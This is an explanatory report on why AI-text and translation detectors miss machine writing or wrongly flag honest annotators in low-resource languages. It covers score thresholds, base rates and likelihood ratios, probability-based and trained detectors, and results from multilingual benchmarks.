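# Why AI-text and translation detectors fail for low-resource languages

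## What annotators submit and what a detector reports

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to have come from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Teachers run detectors on essays, and teams that collect text for research can run them on the work they pay for. Developers have built and tested most detectors on English. Detectors often miss machine-written text or flag honest writers' work in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language tools, even if many people speak them.

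Both mistakes do harm when the texts are training data for language models. Developers pay annotators to write, translate, rate or compare texts because they want to know how speakers of a language write and which answers those speakers prefer. If an annotator secretly has a chatbot do the task, the developer pays for an existing model's writing or judgments instead.

Suppose a team collecting such data can find ten annotators for a language, and each submits 100 pieces of work. Ten is a realistic number. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer project that gathered about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. The median language had 15 annotators. Twelve languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one each.

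### Four kinds of submission

The simplest task to give an annotator is writing free text, such as a question about a local festival and a good answer. The obvious shortcut is to have a chatbot write it in the target language. If the chatbot is weak in that language, an annotator may get a better result by having it write in English and pasting the output into a translation tool. Other annotators draft by hand and ask a chatbot to polish or lengthen the draft. The team has to decide whether polishing counts as outsourcing, preferably before annotation starts.

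Translation is even easier to hand over to a machine, since free tools do exactly that job. *XOR QA* (2020), a multilingual question-answering dataset, reports that some translators from the Gengo service almost copied and pasted the output of existing translation tools, with crucial errors left in. Those translators were screened out after native speakers checked a trial round of 20 questions. Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation by hand, falls between copying and translating unaided. Some projects openly ask for it. Contributors to the Aya project, for example, could edit prompts that a translation model had produced. Traces of machine translation in a submission may therefore come from material the team supplied.

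Teams that compare language models often ask annotators for a preference label, which records which of two model answers the annotator prefers and sometimes how strongly. They may also ask for a written justification of a sentence or two. An annotator can use a chatbot for both, or can read the two answers, choose honestly, and use a chatbot only to write the justification. A machine-written justification therefore does not prove that a machine made the choice.

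Annotators can also outsource a preference label more subtly, by translating both answers into English and judging the translations. A person still makes the judgment, but the translation tool may have removed clumsy phrasing and wrong word endings that a fluent reader would have noticed. In *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), two annotators compared explanations of maths problems from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those from a smaller model adapted to Swahili. They preferred GPT-4o overall, but when they chose the smaller model, their most common reason was its better Swahili, in 12 of 22 cases. Someone reading English translations would have had little basis for those 12 choices.

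Detectors can analyze free text, translations and justifications, though a justification may be too short to reveal much. A preference label contains no text to analyze, so only patterns across many labels can reveal outsourcing. Detectors also can't show that an account has a new user. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, where a buyer may write every word unaided and still not speak the language the seller was hired for.

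### From a score to a flag

A detector gives a text a score that should be higher if a machine wrote it. Products present the result differently. According to Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, the commercial detector GPTZero estimates probabilities for three categories ("AI", "mixed" and "human") and reports the most probable one with a low, medium or high confidence. Its competitor Pangram gives similar labels but no confidence for the document as a whole. Other tools print a percentage, which is hard to interpret. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that "98% AI-generated" might be the probability that a machine wrote the text, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, the text's rank within a reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability.

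Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, an English benchmark, that show how much the false-positive rate can depend on the threshold. GLTR, an early detector based on word probabilities, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Teams usually address this by calibrating the detector. They run it on texts they know to be human and set the threshold so that it flags only a chosen share of them, often 1% or 5%.

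Researchers also often report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can score very well on it and still have a badly placed threshold. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained a detector on Kazakh that reached an AUROC of 0.998 but still flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. Calibration on other human passages reduced that to 0.8%.

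Better engineering cannot remove every error. Schnell imagines an ideal detector that knows, for every possible text x, the probability P_H(x) that a human source produces it and the probability P_A(x) that a machine does. If the two sources are equally common, the detector does best by choosing whichever makes the text more probable, and its average error is then

½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)},

summed over all texts. The sum is the overlap between human and machine writing. Any text that both could have produced adds to it, and no cleverer program can recover information that the text does not contain. A longer text, or a record of how someone typed it, may contain more.

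### How many flags are correct

The team will want to know how likely it is that a flagged submission came from a machine. This depends on the false-positive rate, the detection rate and the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that are machine-made. The team rarely knows the base rate, though researchers have tried to estimate it among crowd workers, partly from keystroke records.

If 5% of the team's 1,000 submissions are machine-made, there are 50 machine texts and 950 human ones. A detector with a detection rate of 80% flags 40 of the 50. How far its flags can be trusted depends on how many of the 950 human texts it wrongly flags.

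| False-positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% | 80 |
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 8 |
| 25% | 40 | 237.5 | 14% | 3.2 |

Detectors in actual use span a wider range than the table. Ozaman calculated the same 5% case from error rates measured on Kazakh and found that 82.9% of a purpose-built detector's flags would be correct, against 6.9% for Fakespot, a publicly downloadable detector trained on English. The 82.9% would fall to 62% if the purpose-built detector's actual false-positive rate were 2.7%, the top of its confidence interval, instead of the measured 0.9%. The drop is this large because honest texts outnumber machine texts by 19 to 1, so a small rise in the false-positive rate adds many false flags relative to the correct ones.

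The share of texts that are machine-made can affect how often a detector's flags are correct as much as the detector's own accuracy does. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of machine texts and flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are correct 95% of the time if half of all essays are machine-made, but only about 16% of the time if one in a hundred is.

The last column of the table expresses the strength of a flag without assuming any base rate. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the work was outsourced than if it was not; for a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Forensic scientists use the same quantity, and *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) sets out the rule that goes with it:

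posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Here the prior odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag from the detector with a 10% false-positive rate multiplies them by 8, giving odds of 8 to 19, or a probability of 8/27 (the 30% in the table). *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that in court the expert supplies the likelihood ratio (here, 8) and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an honest person's text is flagged with the chance that the person behind a flagged text is honest. In the table's first row, the first is 1% and the second is 19%.

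### From texts to people

Because a team pays, warns and dismisses people, it needs to know how often a detector wrongly flags an annotator, as well as how often it wrongly flags a text. If errors are independent, an honest annotator who submits 100 texts to a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of drawing no flags and a 63% chance of drawing at least one. With ten honest annotators, the chance that none is flagged is below 1 in 20,000. If the team dismissed everyone the detector flagged, it would lose about six of the ten.

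Isley and colleagues measured this effect on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was released, so any flag was almost certainly wrong. Each applicant submitted at least five essays. GPTZero labelled 1.4% of the essays from 2020 "AI" or "mixed" at any confidence, and 6.4% of applicants had at least one essay flagged. If errors were independent, five essays with a 1.4% chance each would give 6.8%, so independence was a good approximation there.

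It is unlikely to hold as well for annotators. A writer's habits have little chance to recur across five essays on different topics, but an annotator may write a hundred short answers in the same format, and detectors respond to habits. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts from before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. The highest rates came from detectors that rely on how predictable the words are. Predictability depends partly on style, so it tends to be similar across a writer's texts. Subject matter can have a similar effect. Ozaman's calibrated Kazakh detector flagged 2.4% of human passages that contained no digits and 0.6% of the rest, so an annotator whose assigned topics rarely involve numbers would run a higher risk every time. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false positives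 clustered within websites, probably because page templates triggered the detector. A fixed answer format in an annotation project might have the same effect.

When false positives cluster, a few annotators bear most of the harm. Suppose nine of ten annotators never trigger the detector, while the tenth, whose style happens to resemble machine text, triggers it on one text in ten. The false-positive rate for the whole pool is still 1%, but the tenth annotator collects all the flags, about ten in 100 texts. A cautious manager might act only on five or more flags. If errors were independent, that rule would be safe, because an honest annotator would reach five flags only about once in 290 cases. The tenth annotator, who is also honest, has about a 98% chance of reaching five.

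Multiplying likelihood ratios leads to the same mistake. Suppose one annotator in twenty outsources everything, and the detector has the 10% false-positive rate from the table. If we treat three flags as independent, the combined ratio is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, and the probability of outsourcing is 96%. But if the annotator's ordinary style would have triggered the detector on all three texts anyway, the second and third flags add almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 30%. Running the detector on work the annotator wrote under supervision would help distinguish these cases.

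### What a wrong exclusion costs

In a large English-language crowd, a manager who wrongly drops one worker can quickly hire another. Marivate (2026) writes in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that for many low-resource languages, people with the linguistic and cultural knowledge to judge model output are exceptionally scarce, and that trust between projects and communities is slow to build. Replacing someone also takes work. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, had three native-speaker annotators for each of ten African languages, all of whom went through contracts, training and trial tasks that a language coordinator reviewed. *InstructLR* (2025) relied on five speakers to check its data in Zarma, a language of Niger, and on two each for Bambara and Fulfulde. If a team drops one of two speakers, it has nobody left to compare the other's judgments with.

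Removing an annotator also changes the data. The two annotators in *Show Your Work in Swahili* agreed on only 41% of comparisons. One chose "Tie" 51% of the time and the other never did, so about a quarter of their combined labels are ties. Removing one of them would change that share to about half or to zero, depending on which one is removed.

Keeping an annotator who outsources also does more harm in a small pool. Each of the ten annotators supplies a tenth of the dataset, and Singh and colleagues warn that one person's quality can disproportionately affect a language. How much evidence the team should require depends on how it weighs the two mistakes. If it considers wrongly excluding an honest annotator ten times as bad as keeping one who outsources, it should exclude only when the odds of outsourcing exceed 10 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, that takes a likelihood ratio of more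 than 190. A flag from the best detector in the table has a ratio of 80, which is too low to justify exclusion but enough to justify talking with the writer, as Ozaman recommends.

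## Detectors that measure how predictable a text is

A probability-based detector uses an existing language model, called the scoring model, to measure how predictable a text is. Language models write by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so their output tends to be more predictable than a person's. The detector needs no examples of machine writing, which makes it attractive for a language with no labelled data. The same program that scores English can score Zulu, but its accuracy on Zulu depends on how well the scoring model predicts Zulu.

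### From tokens to a score

The detector first splits the text into tokens, the units that language models process. A token may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. At each point in the text, the scoring model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the detector looks up the probability of the token that does. The negative logarithm of this probability is the token's surprisal, which is close to zero for a near-certain token and large for an unlikely one.

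Suppose the text is "The market opens at noon" and each word is one token. The numbers below are invented. The last column gives the average surprisal if the next token were sampled from the model's own predictions.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.5 |
| market | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.5 |
| opens | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.0 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
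| noon | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 12.90 | 15.0 |

The simplest way to combine the surprisals is perplexity. For a text of L tokens, its logarithm is the average surprisal:

log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The average here is 12.90/5 = 2.58, so the perplexity is e^2.58, or about 13.2. This means the model's average uncertainty about each token is equivalent to a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, so a perplexity detector flags texts that score below its threshold.

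Perplexity alone works badly when the topic is odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked to write about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the request, but the detector is given only the answer. "Capybara" and "astrophysics" rarely appear together, so the text has high perplexity, which suggests a human author. Two widely used detectors correct for this by comparing the actual surprisal with the expected surprisal at each point in the text.

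### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Fast-DetectGPT measures the difference between the two and divides it by a standard deviation. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, call the result conditional probability curvature:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ.

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the whole text. To find μ and σ, the detector keeps the text fixed, draws alternative tokens at every position from a model's predictions, and takes the mean and standard deviation of their total log-probability. In the example, log p(x) is −12.9 and μ is −15.0, so d = 0.7 if σ is 3.

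In English news tests by Bao and colleagues, scores for machine passages clustered around 3 and scores for human ones around 0. Five tokens are too few to reach 3 because the advantage over μ grows in proportion to the text's length, while σ grows only with the square root of the length. A 100-token text with the same average advantage per token would score 3.1. This fits their finding that accuracy rose steadily with passage length. The detector caught 87% of stories written by ChatGPT at a false-positive rate of 1%.

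Binoculars takes a ratio instead, and uses two closely related models that share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL,

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v).

The inner sum runs over every token v that could appear at position i, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for it. Cross-perplexity, or X-PPL, measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other. If the expected surprisals in the table came from such a pair, B would be 12.9/15.0 = 0.86. Low scores suggest that a machine wrote the text. Binoculars would flag the phrase because its score is below 0.901, the threshold Hans and colleagues set. The capybara text scored 0.73. Hans and colleagues report that, on English news, stories and student essays, Binoculars catches over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and flags 0.01% of human ones.

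*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) treats both detectors as versions of one idea. Researchers still use them as points of comparison, as in *SPADE* (2026), which runs both with newer Llama and Qwen models. But both detectors were developed mainly on English. Bao and colleagues tested one other language, German, and acknowledge that no single scoring model covers every language. Binoculars uses a pair of Falcon models by default. A developer can replace them, and *VietBinoculars* (2025) adapts the method to Vietnamese, but replacing them only works if there are other models that predict the language well.

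### What changes in another language

Moving away from English can change the scores of human texts, machine texts or both. The table describes the effects on perplexity.

| Difference from English | Human text | Machine text | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model has seen little of the language | Higher perplexity | Higher, with more overlap with human text | Measured for human text; overlap inferred |
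| More tokens per word, as in many non-Latin scripts | Lower perplexity per token | Lower perplexity per token | Arithmetic, if the text's total probability is unchanged |
| Many forms of each word | Higher perplexity | Probably higher | Measured for human text |
| Generator writes less fluently | No change | Probably higher, with more overlap with human text | Proposed explanation |

There is strong evidence that multilingual models predict many languages badly. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) compared several of them with bigram models, which predict each token from only the one before it. The bigram models did better than XGLM 4.5B in 24% of the languages tested, and better than BLOOM 7.1B in 43%. Both large models date from 2022 or earlier, but they show how extreme the imbalance between languages in training data can be. BLOOM's 1.61 terabytes of training text included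 only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language with 8.1 million native speakers.

With a scoring model this weak, Binoculars tends to label every text human. If a model has learned nothing about a language and gives every token the same probability, the actual surprisal always equals the expected surprisal, so B is exactly 1 for every text. A model that makes confident but wrong predictions pushes B above 1. Hans and colleagues found an average of about 1.35 for random strings of tokens, compared with about 1 for human text. All these values are above the 0.901 threshold, so the detector does not flag the texts as AI-written.

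Binoculars missed much of ChatGPT's writing in all four languages plotted in "Spotting LLMs with Binoculars", including Bulgarian and Urdu. The paper suggests that the two Falcon models Binoculars uses to score text are too weak in such languages, and that a stronger multilingual pair would catch more. It did not test such a pair, but Ozaman's later results on Kazakh support the suggestion, because the choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice of formula.

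*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the same content can take very different numbers of tokens in different languages. One reason is script. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Khmer letter. Chang and colleagues estimate that Khmer needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English for the same content. A tokeniser that works on bytes and was trained on little Khmer can split a single letter into several tokens.

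Splitting a word into more tokens lowers a text's perplexity even when the text is just as predictable. Suppose the tokeniser breaks "market" into three fragments with probabilities of 0.02, 0.625 and 0.8. Their product is still 0.01, so the phrase is as probable as before. The total surprisal of 12.90 is spread over seven tokens instead of five, however, so perplexity falls from 13.2 to 6.3. A perplexity threshold carried over from English would therefore flag more texts, both human-written and AI-generated. Chang and colleagues avoid this distortion when comparing models by calculating the probability of a whole stretch of text instead of averaging over tokens.

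Binoculars is less affected by this problem because it divides total surprisal by total expected surprisal, so the number of tokens cancels out. Fragmentation seriously harms its accuracy only if the scoring model also assigns poor probabilities to the fragments, which is likely if few of them appeared in its training data.

Rich morphology, meaning that each word has many forms, may matter mostly for the same reason. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) examined 1,989 small models covering 252 languages. Perplexity was higher for agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which build words from strings of separate endings, even when the models had trained on equal numbers of tokens. Arnett and Bergen tested three explanations for this gap. They found no evidence that it depends on whether token boundaries match the boundaries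 between endings, and some evidence that poor tokenisation contributes. The gap shrank most when they equalised the amount of training text, after correcting for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that much of the apparent difficulty comes from how developers split, encode and sample the text. A better scoring model could therefore overcome much of it.

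The remaining difference is in the machine text. A generator that is weak in a language may choose words that a good scoring model rates as improbable, which would make its output look human. Ozaman found signs of this weakness in Kazakh. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sometimes switched script in the middle of a word, and 9 of 48 machine passages in a manual check read like machine translation. The effect on detection is unclear, because Ozaman removed the script-switching outputs before testing any detectors, and translation-like text could even be more predictable if it relies on stock phrases.

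Changes in machine text alone can defeat a detector. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* varied how generators picked among likely tokens. In one series of settings, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.95 down to 0.17. At the lowest value, it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text.

### Comparing a text with its shuffled version

In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) propose a detector that measures how much perplexity changes when the text is shuffled. They argue that language models are good at making each passage follow smoothly from the last but do not plan the whole text, so shuffling should raise the perplexity of machine text more than that of human text.

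The detector shuffles the sentences within each paragraph but keeps the paragraphs in order. If a paragraph has only one sentence, it shuffles the words instead. A single model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, then computes the perplexity of the original and the shuffled text. The detector combines these two numbers into several measures, including their sum, difference and ratio.

La Cava and Tagarelli fitted probability curves to the measures on English texts, with separate curves for human writing and for the output of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. For a new text, the detector checks which curve makes each measure's value more likely and goes with the majority result. It can also give no answer when a value is implausible under both curves.

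In English news, shuffling raised the average perplexity of machine-written articles from 4.4 to 66.0, but raised that of human-written articles only from 13.0 to 16.7.

### Results in 18 languages

La Cava and Tagarelli compared their shuffling detector with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on news articles in 18 languages. The articles come from the current version of a benchmark that covered 11 languages when Macko, Moro and colleagues introduced it in *MULTITuDE* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the 5,395 machine texts, about 300 per language, from the headlines of human-written articles. In every language, the shuffling detector used its curves from English news.

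| Language | Missed by Binoculars | Missed by Fast-DetectGPT | Missed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 24.3% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| Portuguese | 43.7% | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 50.8% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| German | 75.7% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| Dutch | 93.3% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Romanian | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| Polish | 98.0% | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Bulgarian | 99.7% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
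| Croatian | 99.7% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Greek | 99.7% | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 100.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| Czech | 100.0% | 73.3% | 11.3% |
| Hungarian | 100.0% | 68.3% | 21.3% |
| Russian | 100.0% | 38.3% | 0.0% |
| Slovak | 100.0% | 82.0% | 22.0% |
| Slovenian | 100.0% | 81.3% | 51.3% |
| Ukrainian | 100.0% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 82.3% | 58.0% | 8.7% |

False positives were rare. Binoculars flagged no human articles in 14 of the languages and at most 1.3% in the others. Fast-DetectGPT flagged at most 2.3%, and the shuffling detector at most 0.4%. The two older detectors failed by missing machine text, as expected from weak scoring models. In Czech, Binoculars flagged no text, human or machine, so its failure to flag a Czech text is no evidence that a person wrote it.

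These error rates come from one threshold per detector, so they don't show whether human and machine scores overlapped or the threshold was in the wrong place. There were so few false positives that the threshold could have been loosened to flag more text. Better thresholds may not be enough, though. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated its thresholds on training data, and statistical detectors still performed worse than trained classifiers in eight widely used languages.

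La Cava and Tagarelli blame tokenisation, arguing that tokenisers split non-Latin scripts and accented letters into more fragments, which makes the probability estimates less stable. The results only partly fit this explanation. Binoculars missed 93.3% of machine texts in Dutch, which uses the Latin alphabet and few accents, but only 50.8% in Chinese. Fast-DetectGPT did better in Russian than in German, and better in Romanian than in Spanish. The amount of each language in the scoring models' training data could matter as much as tokenisation. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the tokeniser while keeping the training text the same.

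### What the shuffling detector may be measuring

The shuffling detector's low miss rates may be partly due to how the articles were split into paragraphs. The detector reorders the sentences in a paragraph, but if the paragraph has only one sentence, it scrambles the words instead, which makes the text far less predictable. In the English news data used to fit the curves, each human article was a single paragraph of about 19 sentences, while GPT-3's articles averaged almost ten paragraphs, most of them one sentence long. The detector therefore reordered sentences in the human articles but mostly scrambled words in GPT-3's.

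La Cava and Tagarelli's figures for other kinds of text support this suspicion. They divided perplexity after shuffling by perplexity before. For news, this ratio was on average 39.3 higher for GPT-3's texts than for human ones. For scientific abstracts, which GPT-3 usually wrote as a single paragraph, the difference was only 0.11.

If the 18-language articles differ in layout in the same way, the detector could succeed by recognising only that difference. Removing paragraph breaks from both kinds of text and repeating the test would show how much the result depends on them. Until that is done, annotation teams should be wary of using the detector on short answers. It would scramble the words of an honest annotator's one-sentence justification, and it has learned to associate the resulting jump in perplexity with machine writing.

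The near-zero false-positive rate also calls for some caution, because La Cava and Tagarelli selected one configuration for the fewest false positives and another for the fewest missed texts. A user may not get both results at once. When the researchers replaced GPT-Neo with the smaller GPT-2 as the scoring model, the average false-positive rate across the 18 languages rose from almost zero to 6.1%.

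The test also leaves out the languages for which annotation teams most need help. All 18 languages tested are national languages with an established online press, and 16 are European. None is native to sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, and none is Turkic or indigenous to the Americas, so Swahili, Zulu, Sindhi, Khmer, Kazakh and Quechua are all missing. The shuffling detector did worst in Slovenian, which has the fewest speakers of the 18, missing about half of the machine texts. One language cannot establish a trend, but this result is a reason to doubt that the 8.7% average miss rate would hold in smaller languages.

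## Detectors trained on labelled examples

A trained classifier learns to separate human from machine writing using labelled texts. Unlike probability-based detectors, it doesn't rely on machine text being more predictable. It can use any difference between the two groups, including ones unrelated to who wrote the texts. In published comparisons, trained classifiers usually beat probability-based detectors by a wide margin. But few low-resource languages have labelled examples, so an annotation team will often depend on a detector trained on other languages.

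### From a multilingual encoder to a detector

Most multilingual detectors start from an encoder, a language model that represents a whole text as a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Two examples are Meta's XLM-R and Microsoft's mDeBERTa, which start out with no information about authorship. XLM-R learned from web text in about 100 languages by filling in hidden words, and mDeBERTa learned from similar text by spotting words that another model had swapped in.

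To make a detector, a developer adds a small output layer. If the encoder represents a text as the list of numbers h, the layer computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text. During training, each machine text adds a penalty of −log p and each human text adds −log(1 − p). The training program adjusts w, b and the encoder itself to reduce the total, a process called fine-tuning. Confident mistakes cost the most: a human text with p = 0.99 adds 4.6, while one with p = 0.6 adds only 0.9.

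For a detector trained on English and Spanish examples to work on Swahili, its encoder must already have learned enough Swahili to represent a Swahili text much as it would a similar English one. The detector must also rely on signs that carry over between languages, such as evenly sized sentences or a lack of specific detail, rather than on English words that ChatGPT overuses. Even then, human texts in Swahili may all score a little higher than human texts in English, in which case the original threshold flags too many of them.

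Cross-lingual transfer is a detector's ability to work in languages that its labelled examples don't cover. Researchers test it by leaving some languages out of those examples. In an early test, Macko and colleagues trained detectors on texts in English, Spanish and Russian and tested them on texts in 11 languages. An omitted language is new to the detector but usually not to its encoder, which may have been pretrained on billions of words of it. Transfer is likely to be much harder for a language that the encoder was barely trained on.

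### Results in eight widely used languages

In DetectRL-X, a benchmark of 3.46 million texts released in May 2026, Wu and colleagues compared 12 detectors in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The human texts date from before 2022 and include academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia, marketing pages and general web text. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max generated the machine texts.

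Wu and colleagues report the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting machine text and one for detecting human text. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target texts caught. If both kinds of text are equally common, a detector that calls everything human scores 33%, so a score of 54% is poor. In each cell below, the first number is for the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, and the second is for a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

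| Test | XLM-R | mDeBERTa | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of texts as in training | 100.0 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 99.5 | 75.9 / 59.8 |
| Languages left out of training | 96.6 / 88.4 | 97.6 / 95.7 | 73.7 / 60.5 |
| Domains left out of training | 94.8 / 85.0 | 96.0 / 90.9 | 75.5 / 58.4 |
| Paraphrased texts | 77.3 / 64.1 | 73.4 / 63.9 | 53.5 / 41.1 |
| Average of all eight tests | 95.6 / 91.3 | 95.5 / 93.2 | 68.2 / 54.2 |

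If each detector in the first row flags exactly 1% of human texts, the highest possible score is 99.5%, so both trained classifiers caught practically every machine text. Binoculars' score of 59.8% means it caught only about 30% of them.

Leaving languages out of training did little harm to mDeBERTa, whose F1 stayed above 95% even in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. XLM-R fell further, to 88.4% at the strict threshold. Wu and colleagues set that threshold on the training data, so the drop could mean more missed machine texts, more human texts wrongly flagged, or both. F1 does not show which, though the difference would matter a great deal to an annotation team. A third trained detector, Biscope, lost about 13 points even at its best threshold, so good transfer depends on the classifier.

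The detectors transferred much worse to new languages when they also had to recognise human drafts that a language model had polished, expanded or condensed. With this third category, mDeBERTa scored 96.8% on familiar languages and 76.3% on new ones, or 59.2% at the strict threshold. A team that allows polishing but forbids full generation needs this distinction. It is also harder to make in short texts. With three categories, mDeBERTa scored 66% on 64-token texts and 97% on 512-token texts.

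Wu and colleagues acknowledge that all eight languages are widely used, and the encoders were trained on large amounts of text in each before fine-tuning. Transfer from English to Arabic therefore shows what happens when labelled examples are missing, but not what happens when the encoder has also been trained on little text in the language, as with many low-resource languages.

### A benchmark with 58 low-resource languages

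*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 languages and classes 58 of them as low-resource. The human texts are articles from fact-checking organisations in 57 languages. Nineteen language models produced the machine texts in 71 languages, mostly by rewriting and translating news. The table gives the F1 scores of four of the nine tested encoders at distinguishing human from machine text.

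| Encoder | New languages, high-resource | New languages, low-resource | All languages in training, high-resource | All languages in training, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 87.3 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 91.2 |
| mDeBERTa | 87.2 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 89.5 |
| XLM-R | 78.9 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 87.6 |
| LaBSE | 82.4 | 78.5 | 88.7 | 93.2 |

When tested on languages left out of training, the nine encoders scored on average only about 5 points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, though even their high-resource scores were well below mDeBERTa's 97.6% in DetectRL-X. The gap grew to about 19 points when the detectors had to sort texts into human, machine-generated, machine-translated and mixed human–AI writing. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 25.3 points, comes from a different task, in which classifiers sorted real and fake news into eight categories.

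When Lucas and colleagues trained on all the languages together, all nine encoders did better in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. This suggests that labelled examples can make up for much of an encoder's weakness. But the reversal is surprising, and the detectors may have learned something other than the difference between human and machine text. The benchmark covers 78 languages but has human originals in only 57, so at least 21 languages have only machine text, and a detector could classify those texts correctly by recognising the language. In the other languages, it could learn to tell fact-checks from news reports. Testing on human and machine texts of the same kind in every language would show how much of the advantage remains.

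The human texts also come mainly from Europe and South Asia, where most of the fact-checking organisations are. Lucas and colleagues say that African and indigenous languages are under-represented, so the average for low-resource languages may overstate detector performance on Zulu or Quechua.

They also tried the simplest alternative to training, asking a general language model whether a text is machine-made. The seven models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, mostly scored close to chance. The best reached 58.2% in low-resource languages. Today's leading models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform.

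### Central European languages

*CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025), a smaller benchmark, shows more clearly how transfer can fail. It tests detectors on news and social media posts in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. It leaves Slovak and Slovenian out of training because it has too few posts in those languages. Each detector was trained on only 3,944 texts, half of them written by humans, whether the texts came from one language or several.

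Four models were fine-tuned as detectors, and the best version of each reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. Two probability-based detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, reached 0.79 and 0.77. Both used mGPT, a multilingual scoring model, so replacing the English-centred default did not close the gap. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best fine-tuned detectors caught 82% to 90% of machine-generated texts, while the probability-based ones caught about 40%.

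Classifiers that other developers had already trained did worst. Macko and Kopal downloaded three, including one built for Chinese, and these caught between 7% and 15% of machine texts, compared with 5% for guessing. A trained classifier's advantage therefore depends on training it for the target languages, or at least for similar ones.

Slovenian shows how far AUROC can mislead. The table gives averages over the four fine-tuned models.

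| Training languages | AUROC on Slovenian | Slovenian machine texts caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| German, Hungarian, Polish | 0.953 | 74.6% |
| German | 0.934 | 70.9% |
| Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish | 0.941 | 27.5% |
| Croatian | 0.859 | 6.8% |
| Croatian, Czech, German | 0.923 | 0.2% |

Detectors trained on Croatian, Czech and German ranked Slovenian texts well but caught almost no machine texts at the 5% false-positive limit. Both results are possible if slightly more than 5% of the human texts receive the very highest scores. This barely lowers AUROC, but any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those texts also leaves nearly all the machine texts unflagged. Calibration cannot fix this because those human texts already score above nearly all the machine ones.

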